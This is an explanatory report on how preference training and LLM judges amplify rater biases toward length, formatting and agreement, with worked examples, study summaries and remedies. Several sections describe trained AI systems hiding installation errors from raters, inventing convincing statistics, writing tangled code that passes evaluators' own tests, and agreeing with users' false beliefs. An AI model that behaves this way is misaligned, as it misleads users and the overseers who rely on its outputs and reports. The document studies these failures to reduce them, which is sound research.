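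In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse training with unlimited labels. They study agreement with a user's false belief, which a rater can see as easily as length. If raters' choices fit the formula, agreeing answers get a higher average reward only when the logarithm above, averaged over pairs, is positive. They can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating each of nine corrections, but only a 1% chance against a tenth that is obviously right. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average logarithm is −0.09, so the corrections get the higher average reward. By the same logic, a strong dislike of the worst padding could outweigh a mild and frequent preference for longer answers.

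### Picking the best of sixteen

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes sixteen answers in the unlinked case, where visible quality v and hidden quality h are independent and each has a variance of 1. The reward model scores them by the sound rater's formula, v + 0.25s. This example assumes that the noise in s comes from the answer rather than the rater, so a study that looks relevant but isn't misleads every rater equally.

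The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. These scores have a standard deviation of 1.118, and each kind of quality rises in proportion to its covariance with the score:

- visible quality: 1.766 × 1/1.118 = 1.58
- hidden quality: 1.766 × 0.25/1.118 = 0.39

Someone who could select on true quality would raise visible and hidden quality by about 1.25 each. The sound rater's choices raise visible quality four times as much as hidden quality, even though the two are equally valuable and she has made no error.

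Hidden quality still rises here, because an answer can be good on both counts. Often the two compete. Under a strict word limit, for example, a table may take the space that a warning about dosage needed. Let the correlation between v and h be −0.5. A sound rater who knows this expects half a unit less hidden quality for every unit of visible quality. Less of h is now left to discover (a variance of 0.75 instead of 1), so she corrects that expectation by only a fifth of the surprise, and her best estimate becomes 0.6v + 0.2s. The table gives the average gains from choosing the best of sixteen:

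| Case | Scored by | Visible quality | Hidden quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Best estimate, v + 0.25s | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.97 |
| Independent | Overweighting, 1.5v + 0.25s | 1.68 | 0.28 | 1.95 |
| Independent | True quality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Competing | Best estimate, 0.6v + 0.2s | 1.40 | −0.28 | 1.12 |
| Competing | v + 0.25s, unaware of the competition | 1.55 | −0.44 | 1.10 |
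| Competing | True quality | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.77 |

When visible quality and accuracy trade off, even raters who estimate overall quality as well as possible will select answers that are less accurate than average. These answers are still better overall, because they gain more in visible quality than they lose in accuracy. A developer who tested only accuracy would see it fall and might wrongly conclude that the raters were biased.

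Overweighting has little effect on which answer wins. In the independent case, it lowers the total from 1.97 to 1.95. It mainly inflates the winner's score, which averages 2.79, more than 40% above the real gain. The sound rater's score averages 1.97, the same as the true gain. Most of the shortfall from 2.50 comes from what raters can't see, and overweighting adds only 0.02.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

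Training changes the chatbot itself, so that it writes high-scoring answers in the first place. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the result is

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

In the *Search Arena* votes, each extra unit of length added 0.334 to an answer's lead. Suppose that before training, a chatbot writes a short answer half the time and an equally good answer one unit longer the other half. After training with β at 1, it will write the longer one 58% of the time, as often as voters would choose it. With β at 5 the figure is 84%, and with β at 10 it is 97%, so a slight preference for length among voters can lead the chatbot to write the longer answer almost every time.

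Training of this kind can strengthen an existing tendency but can't create one. Shapira and colleagues show that the change also depends on how much the chatbot's own answers vary. If it almost never agrees with a user's false belief, rewarding agreement has little effect. The shift can also reverse as β grows, because strong pressure favours the very highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can matter more than the average agreeing answer.

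Shapira and colleagues tested part of this account on public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less likely to agree where correcting replies had.

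They measured both how far the rewards favoured agreement and how that affected selection, but they only inferred that raters' bias was the cause. A reward model could also favour agreement because it doesn't know the right answer. For most questions the rewards favoured correction, so training on preferences doesn't always push a model toward the answer that pleases the user.

### When raters see only part of the work

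A rater can read the whole of a chatbot's answer, but when an AI agent does a task on a computer, she may see only a log of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the rater reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates how good that was. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that she prefers one log to another, using her estimates in place of the true values. The training algorithm treats her choice as if she had seen everything the agent did.

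Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same log, that the rater makes unlimited comparisons, and that her beliefs about which events produced each log stay fixed. They prove that, under these assumptions, training rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on preference labels without a separate reward model.

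They then define two ways in which this can go wrong. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value of the work exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one. They average each over everything the agent does and compare the trained agent with the agent that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained agent looks better, and the rater overestimates it more.
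- **Overjustification:** the trained agent is worse, and the rater underestimates it less.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive. Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to a supervisor, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

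Their main theorem is that a trained agent that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two, compared with a truly best agent that doesn't look best. Apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The trained agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so this difference is larger for the trained agent, which means that its overestimation error is higher, its underestimation error is lower, or both.

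### Hidden errors and verbose logs

In their first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. After installing the drivers, it can stop, install CUDA normally so that any failure appears in the log, or install CUDA with error messages suppressed. Installing both is worth 11 points, the drivers alone are worth 1, and a failure shown in the log is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 if the rater values concealment at −1.

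A log that mentions the drivers and says nothing about CUDA could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. If the installation works half the time, the three options have these average values:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks silence means a hidden failure 50% of the time | Apparent value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
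| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

The moderately suspicious rater trains the agent to hide errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. The agent learns to report errors if the rater suspects concealment more than five-sixths of the time.

But a rater can also be too suspicious. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. The very suspicious rater takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure and values it at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to attempt the CUDA installation with its output visible, even though it will probably fail. This behaviour, called overjustification, has a true value of −2.5.

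The second example concerns Python and an add-on called NumPy. The normal installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a "verbose" option prints a long log that the user would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 6 points, a verbose success 5, Python alone 1 and a failure 0, and the installation again works half the time. The best choice is the quiet installation, worth 3 on average. A rater who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success values it at 1.5, so the agent does better to print the long log, which appears to be worth 2.5 on average. A rater who puts that chance at 90% values the silent log at 5.5, so the agent learns to skip NumPy, which also produces a silent log.

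Lang and colleagues also trained agents using simulated raters. The agents' behaviour changed where the formulas predicted in every test of the first example and all but four tests of the second. These simulations check the mathematics but don't measure how suspicious real raters are.

The assumption that the rater's belief stays fixed matters most. Before training, a 50% chance that silence conceals a failure may be a sound estimate. After training, the agent always hides its failures, so silence after the drivers always means a failure, and the old estimate is wrong. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would make no error on average. The errors arise because training changes what the evidence means and the rater doesn't update their belief.

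Telling the algorithm what the rater believes helps only sometimes. Lang and colleagues tried an algorithm that knew the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation there leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the rater's choices how much more she would value one kind of installation than the other.

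### What happened in training experiments

Long answers were an early effect of such training. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model using a reward model that had learned from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as lengthy answers of lower quality. A developer who read a few answers would probably notice the excess length.

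Preference labels are not the only cause of longer answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, reports that answers grew longer without becoming correspondingly more useful during training on example answers and during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results. Neither stage involves a rater who prefers long answers, though the example answers may have been long because someone preferred them that way. The developers then used RLHF to try to shorten the answers. So even if a model's answers grow longer during training, that alone does not show that raters overweighted length.

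Wen and colleagues looked for a fault that is harder to notice. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

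The reading model trained on one of two reward models, a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was simply whether a program passed its two easiest tests, because the students had relied on simple tests in a pilot study. The results were:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval by evaluators | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
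|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more correct, but it made them more persuasive when they were wrong. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that passed the students' own tests but was so tangled that they had few other ways to check it.

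Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the reading results, reporting what they regard as major bugs in the code. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received only the opening of the passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten lacked the information needed to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to make plausible arguments.

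They repeated the general-reward experiment with the whole passage and a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training to more than 70%, where guessing would give 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50% instead of falling as the reward rose, as it had in the original setup.

The original researchers reply that they withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate a person with no time to read it. Many raters do lack the time, but that doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model in training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether their model would have misled people less. They found milder faults in the programming experiment and would be surprised if these explained most of its result.

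Both versions of the reading experiment are consistent with the best-of-sixteen calculation. Training improved plausibility when the reward could not depend on accuracy, and it also improved accuracy when the reward model could compare an argument with the passage. The size of the original effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a reward model usually has at least some information about whether an answer is right.

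*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers got the evaluator's top rating, 48% more than before. In an online-marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. The comparison doesn't establish that evaluators gave higher ratings because of the misleading language.

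### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Developers can use an LLM judge instead of people to produce preference labels. They can also have it score answers during training, often against a rubric (a list of criteria).

A reward model can learn a much stronger preference for markdown from an AI judge than from people if the judge favours it more consistently. In Soumik's sample of 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 29 times, while the two people chose it in 34 of their 60 verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the people's choices would give markdown a score advantage of ln(34/26), or about 0.27. One fitted to the judge's choices would give it ln(29/1), or about 3.4. Suppose one answer would beat a less accurate one 90% of the time if both had the same layout. If only the less accurate answer used markdown, the more accurate one would still win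 87% of the time under the first reward model, but only 24% under the second.

This calculation uses a very small sample and assumes that the effects of layout and accuracy can be added together. Soumik measured verdicts, but not how training on them affects a chatbot. Still, the calculation shows why a strong, consistent preference is more dangerous in a training signal than a weak or divided one.

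People's tastes also differ, so they partly cancel out. If annotators' weights on length average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for 1,000 annotators will nearly always be between 0.27 and 0.33. A single judge drawn from the same distribution could easily have a weight of 0.8, or one below zero. Collecting a million labels from that judge would reduce the effect of its random inconsistency but leave its weight on length unchanged.

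Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both LLM judges and typed decision models. Five of their eight typed decision models came from the Qwen family of language models. If ten judges each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ratings reduces the variance only to 0.55, and adding more such judges can't bring it below 0.5.

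Errors can spread between developers in the same way. The *Rufus-Air* recipe uses no new human labels and takes its rewards from a public reward model built on a small Qwen model. When its developers trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of varied and complex requests, the reward rose slowly while measured performance on scientific reasoning and instruction-following fell. They infer that this happened because the reward model had difficulty scoring those prompts reliably. Other developers who used the same reward model on similar prompts would risk the same result.

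Shapira and colleagues think their findings support feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid annotators' biases. Whether another model avoids them depends on how it learned to judge. Suppose a judge can tell exactly how accurate an answer is, but its developers trained it to predict the labels of sound, hurried raters. Its best prediction is v + 0.25h, so it will give accuracy a quarter of the proper weight, even though the raters discounted accuracy only because their impressions of it were noisy. Making the judge more capable won't correct the weight, because it will only predict the labels more exactly.

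If the judge's impressions are as noisy as the raters', training it to match the raters makes it give accuracy even less weight than they did, as with the annotator whose pay depended on agreement. A second judge trained on the first one's labels would give accuracy less weight still. This loop is theoretical, and it requires each new judge to learn only from the previous judge's labels. Checking answers against facts at any stage would interrupt it.

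The loop could also be self-limiting for some features. Once nearly every answer has headings, new labels contain almost no information about whether raters prefer them. Length has no such limit, since one answer can always be longer than another.

A rubric specifies which qualities count, but it doesn't make hidden ones easier to see. Suppose the rubric for the medicine answer has ten equally weighted criteria, eight for covering topics such as dosage and side effects and two for making true claims. A judge can verify the first eight by reading the answer. If it can't check the study behind the answer, its scores on the other two will be mostly guesses, and a chatbot can earn 80% of the marks by mentioning every topic. But if a pharmacist wrote the rubric and included the criterion "states that the two drugs interact", the judge could check accuracy as easily as coverage.

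Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judge's biases from its errors. A bias is a shift caused by something irrelevant to the task, such as a confident tone, and an error comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. They tested 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models, counting a changed verdict as bias only if the original verdict was right. Both kinds of judge showed systematic biases, so replacing a reward model with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem.

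The distinction matters less in training. If a judge gives high scores to wrong answers about drug interactions because it knows no pharmacology, training favours those answers just as it would if the judge had scored them highly for their headings. A judge could therefore pass every test for style bias, and training on its scores could still lead a chatbot to give wrong answers. This is an inference from how selection works, since Zhou and colleagues did not train chatbots on their judges' scores.

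## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Most remedies address only a rater's preference for features such as length or headings. They adjust her scores, hide the feature, or train an LLM judge to ignore it. These remedies are usually cheap, but removing the preference doesn't help a rater see whether an answer is accurate. Giving raters better evidence about hidden qualities such as accuracy costs more, but it addresses the larger part of the problem.

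### Adjusting the scores

A developer who already has ratings can estimate how much credit raters gave for length and subtract it. *Length-controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois and colleagues, does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and estimates how often the chatbot would have won if both models' answers had been equally long. The Chatbot Arena team's style adjustment uses the same idea.

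Adjusting scores for length requires no new ratings, but it also removes credit for real quality that accompanies length. Suppose raters add 0.5 points for each unit of length, of which 0.3 reflects useful detail and 0.2 is excessive. If model A's answers are two units longer than model B's and 0.3 points worse in all other respects combined, A is actually better by 0.3 points. Removing the full 0.5 points per unit would make A appear 0.3 points worse.

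| Measure | Model A's lead over model B |
|---|---|
| True quality | 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Raters' scores | 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Scores without any credit for length | 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Scores without the excess credit | 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.3 |

The raters exaggerated A's lead but ranked the models correctly. The full adjustment puts the worse model first. Removing only the excess gives the right result, but the developer has to know that length deserves 0.3. This can't be learned from a regression on the ratings alone, so somebody has to verify the quality of some answers.

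### Hiding the distraction

A developer can convert both answers to plain text before anyone rates them. Soumik recommends this when an LLM judge compares models, although it wasn't one of the nine strategies he tested. A rater can't reward headings she can't see, so this should completely remove the bias toward formatting. The drawback is that she also can't tell whether a table made a complicated answer easier to use. If the developer trains a chatbot on her labels, it won't learn from them when to use headings. Nothing similar works for length, because a rater has to see the whole answer.

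Hiding who wrote an answer takes just as little effort. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models pairs of summaries with the same meaning but different wording. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software. When told that the labels were the wrong way round, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts.

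The two summaries were about equally good, so the effect may be much smaller when one text is clearly better. With the labels one way round, every shift in the verdicts was toward the summary that the labels favoured, but reversing the labels caused almost no shift toward the other summary. This is puzzling, because judges who simply followed labels would have shifted both ways. Still, a developer loses little by hiding names that shouldn't matter.

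Presenting the answers in random order keeps position from favouring either side on average, but position still affects individual verdicts. A developer can instead ask the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Suppose that in 100 pairs, a judge picks the better answer in 70 and the worse answer in 10 regardless of order, and picks whichever comes first in the other 20. If asked once per pair, in random order, it will make about 80 right choices and 20 wrong ones. Asking in both orders halves the wrong choices to 10, but it also leaves 70 right choices and 20 ties, so accuracy falls from about 80% to 70% if ties count as errors.

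Soumik found that judging each pair in both orders lowered the accuracy of all five of his judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The drop ranged from 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 11.1 points (GPT-4o). On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, using both orders raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. A team collecting preference labels could drop the ties or send them to a person, so the main cost is paying for every verdict twice.

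### Giving raters more to check

In the best-of-sixteen example, with visible and hidden quality independent, curing a rater of overweighting raised the total gain in quality by only 0.02. Now suppose she makes four independent checks of each answer's accuracy instead of one, perhaps by opening four references. Her weight on the average of what she finds should rise from 0.25 to 0.57, and the gains change as follows:

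| Rater | Visible quality | Hidden quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweights visible quality, one check | 1.68 | 0.28 | 1.95 |
| Sound, one check | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.97 |
| Overweights visible quality, four checks | 1.58 | 0.60 | 2.18 |
| Sound, four checks | 1.41 | 0.80 | 2.21 |

A biased rater with good evidence selects better answers than an unbiased rater with poor evidence. Four checks take about four times as long as one, so the same budget buys a quarter as many labels. This can be worthwhile, because collecting more labels from hurried raters doesn't make those raters better informed.

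Experts can notice errors that others would miss, but they may still rely on length when in a hurry. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels of quality, following instructions that called for more or less depth, precision, completeness and so on. When the lawyers compared two outputs, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

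That output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so no regression could have separated the effects of length and quality. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up test in which Claude rewrote the lower-quality output to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The share who chose the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the lawyers would have chosen the better output about 57% of the time at equal length, midway between those figures. About two-thirds of their original advantage over chance would then be due to length, though the share could be anywhere from 43% to 94%. The effect of length may also not be bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

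The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, and in half the pairs the outputs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Although each output appeared in two comparisons, the lawyers can hardly have read every one in full. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, or about $48,500 for 3,069 ratings ($16 each). Hosking and colleagues paid their annotators £0.30 per pair.

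An AI assistant that looks for errors could reduce the work of careful checking. Suppose 30 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and the assistant flags 24 of those along with 7 sound answers. Without the assistant, a rater who can't find errors herself can only assume that each answer has a 30% chance of containing one. With it, the chance is 77% for a flagged answer and 9% for an unflagged one. The benefit will be smaller if the model that wrote the answers also checks them, because it may miss the errors it tends to make.

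The flag is also an observable feature, and a rater can overweight it. A rater who always follows it rejects seven good answers and accepts six bad ones. If the assistant quotes the passage that contradicts the answer, the rater can check the flag too.

### Rubrics or overall preferences

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether lawyers judge better by comparing two outputs or by scoring each one against a rubric that legal experts wrote for the task. The output from the higher level received the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, whereas lawyers preferred it in 66.9% of direct comparisons. Rubric scoring also took more than twice as long, with a median of 4.73 minutes.

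The difference was much wider when they pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task. The average correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling cancels random mistakes, so a group will usually get the order right if each member is right two times in three. But it can't correct for a rubric whose points don't track the intended differences. When Yang and colleagues compared the outputs one criterion at a time, they found that the outputs had received the same points in about three-quarters of cases.

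Length makes this result hard to interpret. A lawyer who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the real lawyers did. At equal length, the estimate for comparisons falls to 57%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of judgements. The follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so rubrics may depend on length just as much. Comparisons may capture something about legal quality that is hard to list in advance, or they may give length more influence.

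A medical experiment supports the use of rubrics. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open models recommend drug treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, sometimes with reference documents and sometimes without. The same four models then scored all the recommendations out of 100, using a patient-specific rubric in one condition and only their own medical knowledge in the other. The rubrics were based on professional guidelines and checked by three senior diabetes specialists.

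Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 on each of the seven questions about the treatment. With it, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the gap between recommendations written with and without the documents was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large. The gap grew partly because the scores were more spread out overall. Their spread grew by a factor of 1.68 to 3.67, and a ranking becomes more reliable only if the gap grows faster than the spread.

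The rubrics probably served different purposes. The lawyers already knew enough to judge the work, so a rubric mostly directed their attention. The diabetes rubric listed what the right treatment for each patient had to include, which the AI raters might not have known. It made some hidden quality observable, as the pharmacist's verdict does in the medicine example. Baek and colleagues also compared the rubric with a single score out of 100, not with a choice between two recommendations, so their results don't contradict the lawyers'.

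A rubric can also make raters favour whatever it lists. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives a point for mentioning each of four arguments. A memo that gives each argument one weak sentence scores four, while a memo that develops three of them well enough to win the case scores three. A lawyer choosing between the memos could consider how persuasive they are, but the rubric has no place to record that.

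Tapwal and colleagues found a similar effect in LLM judges. They padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. With an ordinary prompt, the padding increased that summary's share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 points. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the increase was 9 to 14 points. A more confident tone had nearly the same effects. Naming the criteria may have led the judges to reward padding as completeness and confidence as fluency, even though conciseness was also a criterion.

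For questions without a verifiable answer, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses a language model to score answers against a rubric written by legal annotators. Annotators then check each pair of answers, and the dataset keeps only the pairs where they agree with the automatic score. This removes many accidental errors, but it also discards the cases where people and the model disagree, which may be the most informative, and it keeps any mistake they share.

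### Changing the judge

The cheapest way to change an LLM judge is to change its prompt. Soumik compared a plain prompt with one that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. He also tried a combined method, which added scores on five criteria to the analysis and asked for a verdict in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human preference on MT-Bench or the correct answer on LLMBar:

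| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

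Step-by-step analysis never lowered accuracy in these tests, though most of the gains were small. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the preference remained strong. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who looked only at agreement would have thought the method had reduced bias. The method also made three of the five judges less accurate on LLMBar, at least partly because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

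Tapwal and colleagues had more success with a prompt that separates evidence from judgement. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the verdict. Under this procedure, padding or a confident tone shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points. The judges also called 82% to 94% of the equivalent summaries equal, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt.

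Tapwal and colleagues mostly used pairs in which neither summary was better. A tie was the right verdict for those pairs, but a judge that often declares ties is also harder to sway in any test. Their results therefore don't show whether the procedure makes judges miss real differences. They used small models and did not report margins of error or measure the extra cost.

A developer can also train a judge on counterexamples, pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that contained subtle errors but emphasised a feature such as length, citations or a confident tone. They then trained judges to prefer the correct answer. They measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after they added a biasing feature to a pair, and how accurate it was before and after the addition. JudgeBench is a separate test with difficult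 questions. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Counterexamples in training | Correct verdicts lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | No | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLM judge | Yes | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | No | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Yes | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
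| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | No | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Yes | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

The loss of correct verdicts fell by half or more, but accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points on ordinary pairs and by about 3 to 4 points on JudgeBench. Results on three other general tests were mixed. Some of the reward models' drop in accuracy may come from the training method, which Zhou and colleagues changed at the same time. When they added the counterexamples but kept the original method, the Qwen reward model lost 14.4% of its correct verdicts, and its accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 63.1%.

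The trained judges were more accurate after a biasing feature was added to the pairs, which suggests overcorrection, because a judge that ignored the feature would have been about as accurate as before. The Llama reward model first got about 77 of every 100 pairs right. With the feature added, it got about 7 of those wrong but got about 14 of the other 23 right. In most of the tests, as in the training, the feature made the worse answer more attractive. A judge that had learned to penalize confident or well-cited answers would therefore do very well on the tests, but elsewhere it would mark down good answers for their citations.

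Another explanation is that the altered pairs were easier. For most kinds of bias, Zhou and colleagues kept only the altered pairs on which a strong model still agreed with the human preference. Adding each feature to the better answer as often as to the worse one would distinguish between these explanations.

### Paying for accuracy and rotating raters

Paying human raters for accuracy can make them more careful. In Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment, when a worker's bonus was at stake, such payments reduced supervisors' errors about as much as showing them four pages of work instead of one. Doing both roughly halved the average squared error.

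The employer can pay for accuracy only where someone has verified the quality. Suppose properly checking one pair takes $3 worth of an annotator's time and raises her chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 90%. If a pharmacist verifies half the labels, a bonus of $20 for each verified correct label is just enough to make the check worthwhile, because 0.5 × 0.3 × $20 = $3. If the pharmacist verifies only one label in 20, the bonus has to be $200.

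Rare audits therefore reduce spending on pharmacists but make the annotator's pay depend more on chance, and people who dislike risk will want more pay to accept it. Heavy fines had the same drawback for Prendergast and Topel's supervisors. Verification also has to cover every aspect of quality. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, an annotator who earns a bonus only for factual accuracy has little reason to notice that an answer is unreadable.

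Employers can also rotate raters so that workers don't know whom to flatter, as in the field experiment with Chinese state employees. But rotation can't remove a preference that most raters share. If most annotators prefer long answers, a chatbot that learns to write them will still get high ratings when the annotators change.

### An audit for preference labels

Suppose a company has 50,000 preference labels for answers to medical questions, some from paid annotators and some from an LLM judge. It suspects that both give too much weight to length and formatting.

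The team first writes down what a label should mean, for example that the chosen answer is more accurate or, if both are equally accurate, easier to use.

It then draws 400 ordinary pairs at random from those in which one answer is noticeably longer. A pharmacist, who can consult references but can't see the existing labels, decides which answer is better under the definition. At 20 minutes a pair and $125 an hour, this costs about $17,000. A second pharmacist repeats some of the pairs to check how reliable the first one's verdicts are.

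Annotators and the LLM judge rate the same 400 pairs of answers in random order, with the same instructions and no names. They give the probability that each answer is the better one, because a choice alone can mislead. If longer answers are better 60% of the time, a sound rater with no other evidence will always choose the longer answer, but will give it a 60% probability of being better.

The team also makes matched versions of another 200 pairs. It adds headings to one answer, or padding that contains no new information, and does this to the better answer as often as to the worse one. Each annotator sees only one version of a pair. The LLM judge also rates some unchanged pairs twice, so that the team can subtract changes that happen by chance. The results might look like this:

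| Measure | Annotators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the longer answer (the pharmacist prefers it in 60% of pairs) | 72% | 63% |
| Change in an answer's probability after padding | +6 points | +1 point |
| Change in an answer's probability after adding headings | +2 points | +15 points |

With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the pharmacist's 60% is about 5 points. The annotators are clearly too confident in longer answers, but the judge may not be. Most of the judge's strong style bias is a mistake under the company's definition, which counts ease of use only when the answers are equally accurate. The company can give the judge plain text.

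To correct for length, the team then fits a regression that predicts the pharmacist's verdict from the differences in reward and length between the two answers. If the reward model already gives length the right weight, length will add nothing to the prediction. If the coefficients are instead 0.8 for reward and −0.16 for length, the company should subtract 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 points of reward for each unit of length, which removes only the excess credit. It should test the correction on verified pairs that it did not use in the regression.

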